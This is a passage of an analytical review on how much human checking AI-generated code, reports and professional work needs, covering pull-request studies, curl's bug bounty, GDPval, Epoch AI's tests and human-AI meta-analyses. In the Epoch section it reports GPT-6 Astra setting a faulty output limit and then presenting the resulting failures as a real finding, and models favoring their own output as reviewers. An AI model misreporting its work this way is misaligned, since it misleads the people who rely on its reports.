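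A pull request can also be rejected because nobody had time for it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes studies in which common reasons for rejection include reviewers abandoning the request, duplication of other work and failed tests. Larger changes are less likely to be accepted.

### How much review takes place

Maintainers leave most of the agent code they accept unchanged. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 9,427 pull requests by four agents and found that developers accepted 74.1% without modification. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually checked 364 merged requests and found feedback to the agent in 7.7% and changes by a reviewer in another 7.7%. Nearly all the requests with feedback or reviewer changes involved Copilot's agent or Devin. Only one of 167 requests by OpenAI's Codex showed any human involvement.

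Someone may still have tested and corrected the Codex code on their own computer before opening the pull request, and the project's records wouldn't show it. This gap affects nearly every study of pull requests, because much of the editing may happen before the records begin.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that whether independent review has become more or less common depends on who counts as the code's author. If the agent is the author, the person who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and independent review has fallen sharply. Either way, agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's and attract fewer comments per line.

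Other models do much of the recorded reviewing of agents' code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but more than half of those were reviewed only by AI systems. About 30% of all the pull requests had a recorded human review, though maintainers can read code without leaving a comment. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent.

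In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of code and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments for AI-written code than for human-written code. AI-written code could still receive fewer comments overall, because these figures leave out code that nobody commented on. AI reviewers also give developers more to read. Projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's, so developers had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they used.

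### Repairs after the merge

Some faults are found only after code is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one within 30 days. Over the same period, 3.68% of merged agent requests and 2.34% of merged human requests received such a repair. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent requests, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

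These rates are low, and they cover only faults that someone noticed and fixed quickly. The difference may partly reflect when people test their code. If a programmer finds a bug before submitting the code, no repair appears in the records. Someone who merges an agent's work within minutes may find the same bug the next day and submit a second request.

When agents' code needed repairs, the same agent submitted 69.6% of them, but this figure doesn't show who noticed the fault or told the agent to fix it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code and counted every later edit, not just repairs. They found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code, whichever way they counted.

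Rahman and colleagues also compared code from agents that developers supervise to some degree, mostly Copilot, with code from the more autonomous Devin. The supervised agents' code tended to stay unmodified longer than human code. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that Devin's code needed changing sooner than human code, but only three did once they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

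This is weak evidence that supervision helps, since Copilot and Devin differ in many other ways and people use them for different work. Code can also survive because nobody uses it.

### Editing the agent's code before saving it

The closest evidence on human editing comes from logs of coding sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The logs record who wrote each line in a *commit*, a set of changes that the developer saves to the project. The table groups sessions by who wrote the committed code and gives median time and cost. Its last column is calculated from ratios reported in the paper.

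| Who wrote the code | Share of sessions | Minutes per 100 lines | Model cost per 100 lines | Agent's code that reached a commit | Security warnings per line (human code = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25.0% | 7.6 | $1.33 | – | 1 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 5.5 | $0.92 | 55.9% | 1.2 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 41.1% | 10.7 | $2.71 | 65.0% | 3.8 |

Sessions in which the developer and the agent both wrote code were the fastest and cheapest, and their code had only slightly more security warnings than human-written code. When the agent wrote almost all the code, developers kept more of its output, but the code had nearly four times as many warnings. Baumann and colleagues note that these developers may have checked the code less closely, which would fit the concern about automation bias.

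The developers chose how to work, so the table can't show that editing made the code safer. They may write more of the code themselves when security matters, or leave quick experiments to the agent. The warnings also come from a program that searches for suspicious patterns, and not every warning is a real weakness.

Developers who wrote none of the code could still give the agent detailed directions, as people could in the drawing experiments. Baumann and colleagues call these agent-written sessions "vibe coding". Across all sessions, developers corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of their turns. The comparison is therefore mainly about editing and offers little evidence about direction.

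The number of commits in a pull request is a rougher sign of rework, and it seems to point the other way. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, each additional commit goes with about 5% lower odds of merging. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that merged agent pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. Task difficulty probably explains much of this, because harder tasks need more revisions and are still more likely to go wrong. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds more commits in Devin's pull requests than in comparable human ones, and suggests that developers may have been correcting the agent's code.

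### What reviewers want from contributors

Reviewers say they judge agents' pull requests mostly by what the person behind them has done. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Few saw AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a pull request. Respondents wanted a limited change, a reason that fits the project, evidence of testing, a person who answers questions and someone to maintain the code later.

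When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". Office workers face a similar problem when colleagues send them unfinished AI output. But a survey records only what reviewers say they do, and the light reviews in the project records suggest that many agent requests pass review without meeting these conditions.

Projects have begun to write such conditions into their rules. A study cited in the survey found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Disclosure has proved hard to enforce in one project.

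### How curl ended its bug bounty

curl is a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. From April 2019 it ran a *bug bounty*, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report without finding a flaw, while maintainers still had to investigate each one.

According to LWN's coverage of a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, the project tried several countermeasures. It added a question about AI use to the submission form, but senders answered honestly only for the first few reports. Banning accounts did little, because a banned user could open a new one the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

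ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports, citing an email by Stenberg, that curl's program received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026, bringing the year's total to 20. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none was a security flaw. If three maintainers each spent half an hour on every report (hypothetical figures), reviewing the seven would have taken 10.5 hours of work, while the senders would have needed only a few minutes each.

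In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying bounties on January 31 to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". The change aimed to weaken the incentive to send such reports rather than to speed up their review.

The problem was unchecked reports, but AI can also help people write good ones. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A successful ban on AI would have blocked those too. Maintainers needed someone to confirm each flaw before reporting it, but they couldn't tell from the text whether anyone had.

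### What tests can take over

A computer can do some of this confirmation. An automated *test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. If a function calculates pay, a test might check that eight hours at $20 an hour gives $160. Many projects run all their tests whenever someone proposes a change, a practice called *continuous integration*. Similarly, a bug report can include a short program that crashes the software, which a maintainer can run before reading the explanation.

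Tests save the most time when they reject bad work before anyone reads it. Suppose ten pull requests arrive, each takes 30 minutes to review, and four are faulty. Reading them all takes 300 minutes. If tests reject three of the faulty ones, the reviewer reads seven and finishes in 210 minutes.

One of those seven is still faulty, and it is probably the hardest to spot because it passed every test. The reviewer also has to stay alert while most of the code is sound. The physicians checking draft replies to patients often failed to stay alert in this way.

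Tests check only the cases that someone thought of. The Sunday-pay function could pass the test above and still pay the wrong amount on a public holiday. If one model writes both the code and the tests, it may misunderstand the request the same way in both, and the faulty code will pass. A reviewer who knows what the program is supposed to do can catch this by reading only the tests. Daull and colleagues saw a related failure in their tool-building system, where the automatic Critic sometimes accepted programs that ran correctly but produced misleading text.

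Cynthia and colleagues found that occasional contributors were more likely than a project's main developers to merge agents' code without running any checks.

### What proofs can take over

A *machine-checked proof* can cover every possible input to a program instead of a few examples. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program meets it. A small, trusted proof checker then checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

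People still have to read the specification, and a mistake there can make the proof worthless. Suppose a library wants a program that sorts its loans by date, and the specification requires only that no loan in the result has an earlier date than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification must also require the result to contain exactly the same loans as the original list.

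A proof shortens the review time *r* in the break-even rule when the specification is much shorter than the program. Checking a two-sentence specification of sorting is quicker than checking 300 lines of optimized sorting code. The saving is smaller for a web page that should look inviting, because nobody can state that requirement precisely. A proof also relies on assumptions about the computer and the other software that the program uses, and it covers speed only if the specification does.

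Neither tests nor proofs can establish whether a project needs a change or who will maintain it in two years. Human reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' data often asked why a change was necessary or explained how the project works, while over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. A pull request that duplicates someone else's work can pass every test and include a valid proof, so a maintainer still has to notice the duplicate and reject it.

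## Business and professional work: delegating, checking and redoing

Someone who knows the subject has to read a market analysis to check it, because a computer can't test it by running it. Estimates of how much time a model saves often leave out the time spent on this reading. OpenAI's GDPval, the source of the earlier break-even figures, includes estimates with and without it, which differ by a factor of 80 for GPT-5.

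### The tasks in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues picked the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in each of the nine sectors that produce more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the published results come from 220 of these. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished version, which might be a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. The median task took five hours and the longest took 100.

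Every model attempted each task three times. Three graders from the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's version without knowing which was which. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. A reviewer can notice some of these faults, such as a missing file, in seconds. But all the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, and a reviewer may have to check the reference files to find those errors.

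GDPval's tasks exclude work that depends on a company's own software, on personal data or on talking to colleagues. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on GDPval and two similar tests wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

### What review does to the saving

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the saving under three arrangements. In the first, nobody checks the model's work. In the second, which follows the break-even rule, an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it fails. In the third, the expert keeps requesting and reviewing new attempts until one is good enough. The table shows how many times faster or cheaper each arrangement is than an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means it is slower or more expensive.

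| Model | Attempts that beat the expert's version | Speed: no review | Speed: one attempt | Speed: repeated attempts | Cost: no review | Cost: one attempt | Cost: repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

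GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per attempt, and an expert took 109 minutes to review the result. In 61% of cases the expert then spent 404 minutes doing the task, which added an average of 246 minutes across all cases. The total was about 360 minutes per task, 44 fewer than without the model. The model cost 76 cents, the review $86 and the redone work an average of $220, for a total of $307, compared with $361 without the model.

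An expert would need about 2.6 tries to get a usable version from GPT-5, and the total time falls to 291 minutes. With GPT-4o, the expert would need eight tries and almost 15 hours, more than twice as long as doing the work by hand.

The repeated-attempts figure assumes that every new attempt has the same 39% chance of success on every task. AutoResearchClaw's repeated runs suggested that a system may instead keep failing on the same topics. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average would still be 39%, but allowing a second attempt would raise the expected time from 360 minutes to about 395, because the expert would review two bad versions of every hard task and then do the task anyway. An expert who allowed unlimited attempts would never finish the hard tasks.

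Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate underrates the model, since an expert would improve the request after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. They may be right, but that is a different process from repeating the same request in the hope of a better result.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

The 109 minutes counted as review is actually the time graders took the first time they saw a task. They had to read someone else's request and files, then compare at least two finished versions. A manager who had written the request might need less time, because they would already know much of the background and would have only one version to read. But the graders only had to decide which version was better. An accountant who signs off a report has to trace the figures, and might need longer than 109 minutes. If review took 153 minutes, GPT-5's 44-minute saving would be gone.

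Time spent briefing the model would come out of the same 44 minutes. The break-even rule includes that time, but this calculation leaves it out because the requests already existed. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues tried less detailed requests, which were on average 42% as long and gave no hints about where to find the data or how to approach the problem. An official who spends three-quarters of an hour assembling the files and explaining the task may therefore save no time on a task like these.

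The formula also leaves out repairs, so it understates the saving. If repairing an attempt took half as long as starting again, the expected time would fall to 237 minutes and the speedup would be 1.7.

Even the 404 minutes are uncertain. A table in the same paper gives the average completion time for the 220 tasks as 9.49 hours (569 minutes), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With that figure, one attempt by GPT-5 would make the expert about 1.24 times as fast and save nearly two hours.

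General instructions, written once, also helped. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and check them for cut-off text and other layout faults before handing them over. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. By the one-attempt formula, five points are worth about 20 minutes of expert time per task. That is a good result for a page of instructions that anyone can reuse, although most of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors.

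### The price of a missed error

None of these estimates includes the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. They don't estimate this cost, but their other figures can be used to calculate how high it would have to be to cancel the saving.

Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing versions as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is up to 1.8% of everything it produced. One attempt with GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. If reviewers missed every catastrophic version, the saving would disappear once these mistakes cost an average of about $3,000 each. If reviewers missed one in three, the average would have to be about $9,000, which a wrong diagnosis could easily cost.

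These thresholds are rough, since 3% of the failures in a set of 220 tasks can't be many cases. They also leave out the merely bad versions, which are much more common and may take a few hours each to fix.

### What counts as usable

The calculation accepts the model's work only if it beats an experienced professional's, a standard few managers set for their staff. If only the "bad" and "catastrophic" versions count as unusable, which are about 29% of GPT-5's losing ones, at least four attempts in five pass. The expected time would then be about 185 minutes, and GPT-5 would make the expert 2.2 times as fast.

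Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech collected more than 17,000 ratings of model outputs on over 3,000 text-based tasks from workers in the relevant jobs. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the share of outputs rated at least minimally sufficient rose from about 50% to 65%. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, uses a stricter standard, which is whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier ones did, but human evaluators still judge every deliverable.

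GDPval's scores are similarly ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, scored 47.6% counting both wins and ties, while the 39.0% for GPT-5 in the time estimates counts only wins.

Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, advertises "Professional outputs that match industry standards". But OpenAI doesn't seem to have repeated the calculation of working time, including review, for any model after GPT-5. If a newer model won 80% of the comparisons and review still took 109 minutes, the expert would finish about 2.1 times as fast as without the model and would spend more than half of the working time on review.

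### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, tested newer models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help, so this was autonomous generation with a good briefing.

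The staff graded the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of them on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six fully met the standard for employees on any task, but when analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor.

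The result "none on any task" understates the models' abilities, because Epoch removes tasks that they can already do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A model's work can also be useful when its first attempt fails, since a person's first draft often needs revision too.

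How useful a model's output is depends on what the reviewer has to fix, and the faults in these tasks vary enormously. Fable 5.1 was given several examples of Epoch's house style but still made a graph with far too much information in it. A designer can see the problem at once and may be able to fix it by deleting things.

A harder case was a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Correcting the write-up alone wouldn't help much, because someone has to notice that the finding comes from the setup, raise the limit, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. An editor who only had the finished report might well leave the error in, as happened at a late checkpoint in the automated research projects.

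Hong also found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, stopped after their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. A reviewer can't fix an unoriginal research plan by editing it and has to come up with a better idea, which is work the model was supposed to save.

Epoch also could not easily have handed the review to another model, because the models favored their own output over better human work. GPT-5 similarly favored the results of its own instructions in the drawing experiment.

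Mollick (2026), a business professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, is more enthusiastic about the model. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls it almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but also says its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. Epoch's examples fit that description. A reviewer who used a checklist to verify every name and number wouldn't discover that way that a report had missed its main point.

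Epoch's scores don't measure how long it would take to bring the outputs up to standard. An output that meets 82% of the requirements could need another ten minutes of work or another two days, depending on which requirements it misses. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements first. The set of tasks is also small and reflects the preferences of one research institute. Timing staff as they brought each output up to standard, and as they did the same tasks without AI, would directly test whether the models save work.

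### Consultants who chose how to use the model

In both of these tests, the researchers decided in advance how much people would be involved. Randazzo and co-authors let professionals decide for themselves and observed what they did. In their field experiment, consultants used GPT-4 to solve a business problem (Fortune, 2026). The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, some of whose members took part in the research, says the consultants came from the Boston Consulting Group and all had the same strategic task.

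There were 244 consultants and nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model. The researchers sorted people into three styles, with names that have since become popular in management writing:

| Style | Share | What they did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over all or nearly all of the task | Fastest; polished but lacking depth |
| Centaurs | 14% | Used the model for selected parts and kept control of the whole | Most accurate; among the most persuasive |
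| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked with the model on every part, challenging and checking its output | Among the most persuasive |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The results come from *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, a summary of the Fortune article, which ranks the groups but does not give the size of the differences.

The cyborgs, who were probably the most involved with the model, weren't the most accurate. Perhaps a long exchange with a model improves the case for whatever answer it has already suggested, including a wrong one. The centaurs asked narrower questions and did more of the reasoning themselves, so a bad suggestion had less chance to affect the rest of their work. If so, a manager who judges reports by how convincing they are would see no difference between the two groups. The researchers would have to compare the exchanges behind right and wrong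 answers to show that this explanation is correct.

The consultants chose their own styles, or "naturally sorted" into them, according to another summary, Briefly. As with the authors at Agents4Science, the ranking may reflect the people more than the styles. The best analysts may have felt able to do most of the work without GPT-4. There were also only about 34 centaurs.

A firm that told all its consultants to work like centaurs therefore might not get the centaurs' accuracy. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Handing over a whole task reduces accuracy less when the model is right more often, so the gap between the groups might be smaller now.

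MIT Sloan reports that the researchers think 27% may underestimate the share of self-automators among office workers in general. The self-automators gave up the chance to build their own expertise, according to the summary of the Fortune article. That could make them worse reviewers later, since someone who has never worked through this kind of analysis would have trouble checking it.

### Polished work that a colleague has to redo

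A self-automator saves time, but if the resulting report is inadequate, its recipient has to work out what is wrong, ask for a new version or redo it. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, call such material *workslop*, which they describe in a quotation in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) as work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". Curl's maintainers had a similar problem when they had to investigate unchecked reports, but they could close the program that accepted them, whereas an employee can't stop accepting memos from colleagues.

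The evidence comes mainly from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025, with the main results given in BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of all the work they received. More than half (53%) admitted sending it at least some of the time. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers.

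Respondents said each case of workslop took them almost two hours to deal with. From this and their salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. The two figures roughly agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since 4,000 people at $186 a month cost $8.9 million a year. Some coverage makes it sound as if the $186 applies to every employee.

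### Two hours or twenty minutes

The $186 cost estimate covers all the time spent on each case, which averaged 1 hour and 51 minutes. BetterUp reports from the same survey that this was only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves, so the estimate looks much less impressive.

It isn't clear who would have spent the other 91 minutes if the sender hadn't used AI. Recipients may have meant that they would have spent 91 minutes reading and building on a colleague's unaided work anyway. In that case AI added only 20 of the 111 minutes, and the sender may have saved more than that. Or recipients may have meant that the sender would have needed 91 minutes to do the job properly. Then the sender has passed the job to someone who takes 20 minutes longer, and the company has lost those 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent with the model.

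On both readings, somebody would have done most of the two hours of work even without AI. If only the extra 20 minutes count, the monthly cost per recipient falls from $186 to about $34, and the annual cost for the large company from $9 million to about $1.6 million. Those costs are still substantial, but the main harm on the second reading is unfairness, because one person does another's work and may not get the credit.

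Even the 20-minute figure relies on memory and guesswork. Respondents recalled how long they had spent on a bad document in the past month, then estimated how long a version made without AI would have taken. The developers in METR's study badly misjudged how AI had affected their speed, even on work they had just done. Irritation probably also makes wasted time seem longer. BetterUp's pages give different averages, 1 hour and 51 minutes on one and 1 hour and 56 minutes on the other.

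Recipients also had to guess whether a document came from a model. People wrote long, empty memos before 2022, and the survey can't show how many of these cases would have happened without AI. Workslop is bad by definition, so measuring the time it wastes leaves out the time saved by good AI-generated documents, which a company also needs to know when deciding whether to allow AI.

BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits if they believe that problems with how people work together are costly. That gave it a reason to publicize the $9 million figure rather than the 20-minute one. The survey answers could still be accurate, and the partnership with Stanford's Social Media Lab is some reassurance. The most believable finding is perhaps that 53% admitted sending workslop, since people rarely exaggerate their own bad work.

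Better evidence about rework in offices is still hard to find a year later. In February 2026, AB magazine, a publication for accountants, was still citing the same survey and its 20-minute figure, along with reports that workslop annoys people and damages trust between colleagues. Epoch's grading identifies faults in a model's output much more carefully, but the graders knew what they were looking for and nobody had passed the work off as finished. The grading doesn't show how often such work reaches a colleague or how long the colleague spends on it.

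Companies could measure this using the edit histories of shared documents, which record who changed what and when, instead of relying on people's memories. Researchers could then compare the hours that senders and recipients spend on similar reports made with and without a model. They would need to include the recipients' hours, because counting only the senders' would make workslop appear to save a lot of time.

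## Pooled results, and whether stronger models need less human help

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of task on a few dozen people, so any single result could be due to chance. A *meta-analysis* combines many experiments into one average effect. Because the experiments use different scales, researchers first convert each result into a standardized difference, usually Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples.

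### The average up to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI wasn't generative. Typically, a program classified an image or a text, and a person saw its answer and made the final decision.

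People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07).

A person working with an AI often performs somewhere between the two working alone, so the team can do better than the person and still do worse than the AI. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with a program's help. The program alone was right 73% of the time.

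Comparing the team with the better of the person or the program working alone sets a demanding standard, since a manager has to choose between them before seeing the results. The standard is also slightly biased against the team, because even if the person and the program are equally good, chance will make one look better, and the comparison always uses that one. With 50 measurements behind each average, this bias would raise the standard by about 0.08, too little to explain the whole loss.

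The loss came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the team did better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), but this average rests on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks combine a part that needs human insight with a lot of routine work that AI can do as well as people or better. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each did the whole job, and then the person picked an answer.

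### What newer meta-analyses found

The same researchers have since turned to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35).

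Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the model alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to 0.20. They also pooled different outcomes, including completion time. A person working with a model can hardly be faster than the model alone, so any speed results among the 171 would make the pooled loss look larger than the loss in quality.

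The agents that did the analysis may have made mistakes too. GPT-6 Astra decided which papers to include and extracted the numbers, and Claude Fable 5.1 checked samples of 30. Claude found no wrong averages or sample sizes, but agreed with only 83% of the inclusion decisions. Most of the disagreements arose because it couldn't open the full text.

Meta-analyses of creative work find that AI helps people, but their estimates of the gain differ. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a gain of 0.27 over people working alone. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* reports a gain of 0.54 based on 44 studies, but warns that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished (publication bias).

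Models working alone weren't clearly more creative than people. Holzner and colleagues found a difference of −0.05, and *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, by Biskjaer and de Rooij, also found no significant difference. Both papers cover studies from before mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

AI also makes people's ideas more alike, as it did in the car experiment. Holzner and colleagues estimated that diversity fell by 0.86, but from only six results. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026) pooled 61 results and found a smaller effect of 0.33, which is probably the better estimate.

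The evidence from medicine is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies. Working with a model improved the quality of documents but didn't save time overall, and factual error rates were still roughly 26% to 36%. Doctors working with a model didn't always do better than the model alone.

These analyses share some of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. *AutoAnalysis* started its search partly from the studies in Holzner's and Wang's reviews. Results within each analysis also vary so much that the average predicts poorly how any particular task will turn out.

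### When the reviewer knows better

In the 2024 pooled results, human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54) but still better than people alone (*g* = 0.74).

The hotel-review researchers also asked people to classify pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time and the program 73%, but together they reached 90%. For every 100 pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the program's 27 mistakes, and the program must have prevented at least 9 of the 19 mistakes people would have made alone.

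With the hotel reviews, people's changes introduced more errors than they corrected. If they overruled the program on 20 reviews out of 100, for example, a net loss of four correct answers means the program had been right on 12 of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

However, a reviewer doesn't strictly have to be better than the model on average to improve its output. A lecturer may write worse slides than a model and still improve the model's slides by correcting a grading policy that wasn't available to the model. The reviewer must be able to recognize and fix faults that the model can't, without spoiling the parts that were already right.

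*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. In its model, a person and an AI each have some information about the right answer, and the person uses the AI's advice imperfectly. If the AI is too weak, the harm from misusing its advice outweighs the benefit. If it's strong enough, it does better alone. The team can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only when the AI's strength is between these limits, and this range narrows as the two rely more on the same information. When their information overlaps little, even a fairly weak AI can help.

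This helps explain why dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having both do the same job. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better against both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This result is tentative, because the experiments also differed in other ways and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

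In medical diagnosis, physicians hardly benefited from using a model that far outscored them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 could have gained 16 points on their median score by adopting its answers, but they would have needed a reason to trust those answers over their own.

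Editing can also take a lot of effort without fixing the main weakness. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people made an average of 300 edits to each scientific abstract. Before editing, the AI-written abstracts had better structure than the human ones but worse overall coherence. The edits made them more concise, but they remained less coherent than the human ones.

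### The same tasks with 13 models

If the relative-skill condition holds, people should add less as models improve, and eventually make the result worse. To test this, researchers have to change the model while keeping the tasks and the person's role the same.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models, which they could use through a chat window. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analyzing test results. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, they also graded answers the models had produced alone.

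| How the work was done | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| Person with a weaker model | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0–6.0 |
| Person with one of the strongest models | about 4.3 |

Human involvement raised the grade by 0.6 to 1.0 points with a weaker model but lowered it by 0.7 to 1.7 points with the strongest. Every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised the grade for the model alone by about half a point, while the grade with a person stayed the same, so the person's contribution fell by the same amount.

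Merali concludes that people actively made the best models' work worse. But participants wrote their own requests rather than being given the graded answers to edit, and many may have asked for help with only part of the task. Some of the loss could come from poor requests or from not using the model enough. Giving everyone the same finished answer to edit would show how much of the loss came from harmful edits.

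Merali also suggests that people stop once the work reaches a standard they consider good enough, but the pay makes this less convincing. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 if they scored at least 5, so those with the strongest models could often have doubled their pay by submitting the model's own answer. They probably either never saw such an answer or didn't realize it was better than theirs.

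Most participants came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, people from such platforms benefited less from AI than others did, so a company's own staff might make better use of a strong model.

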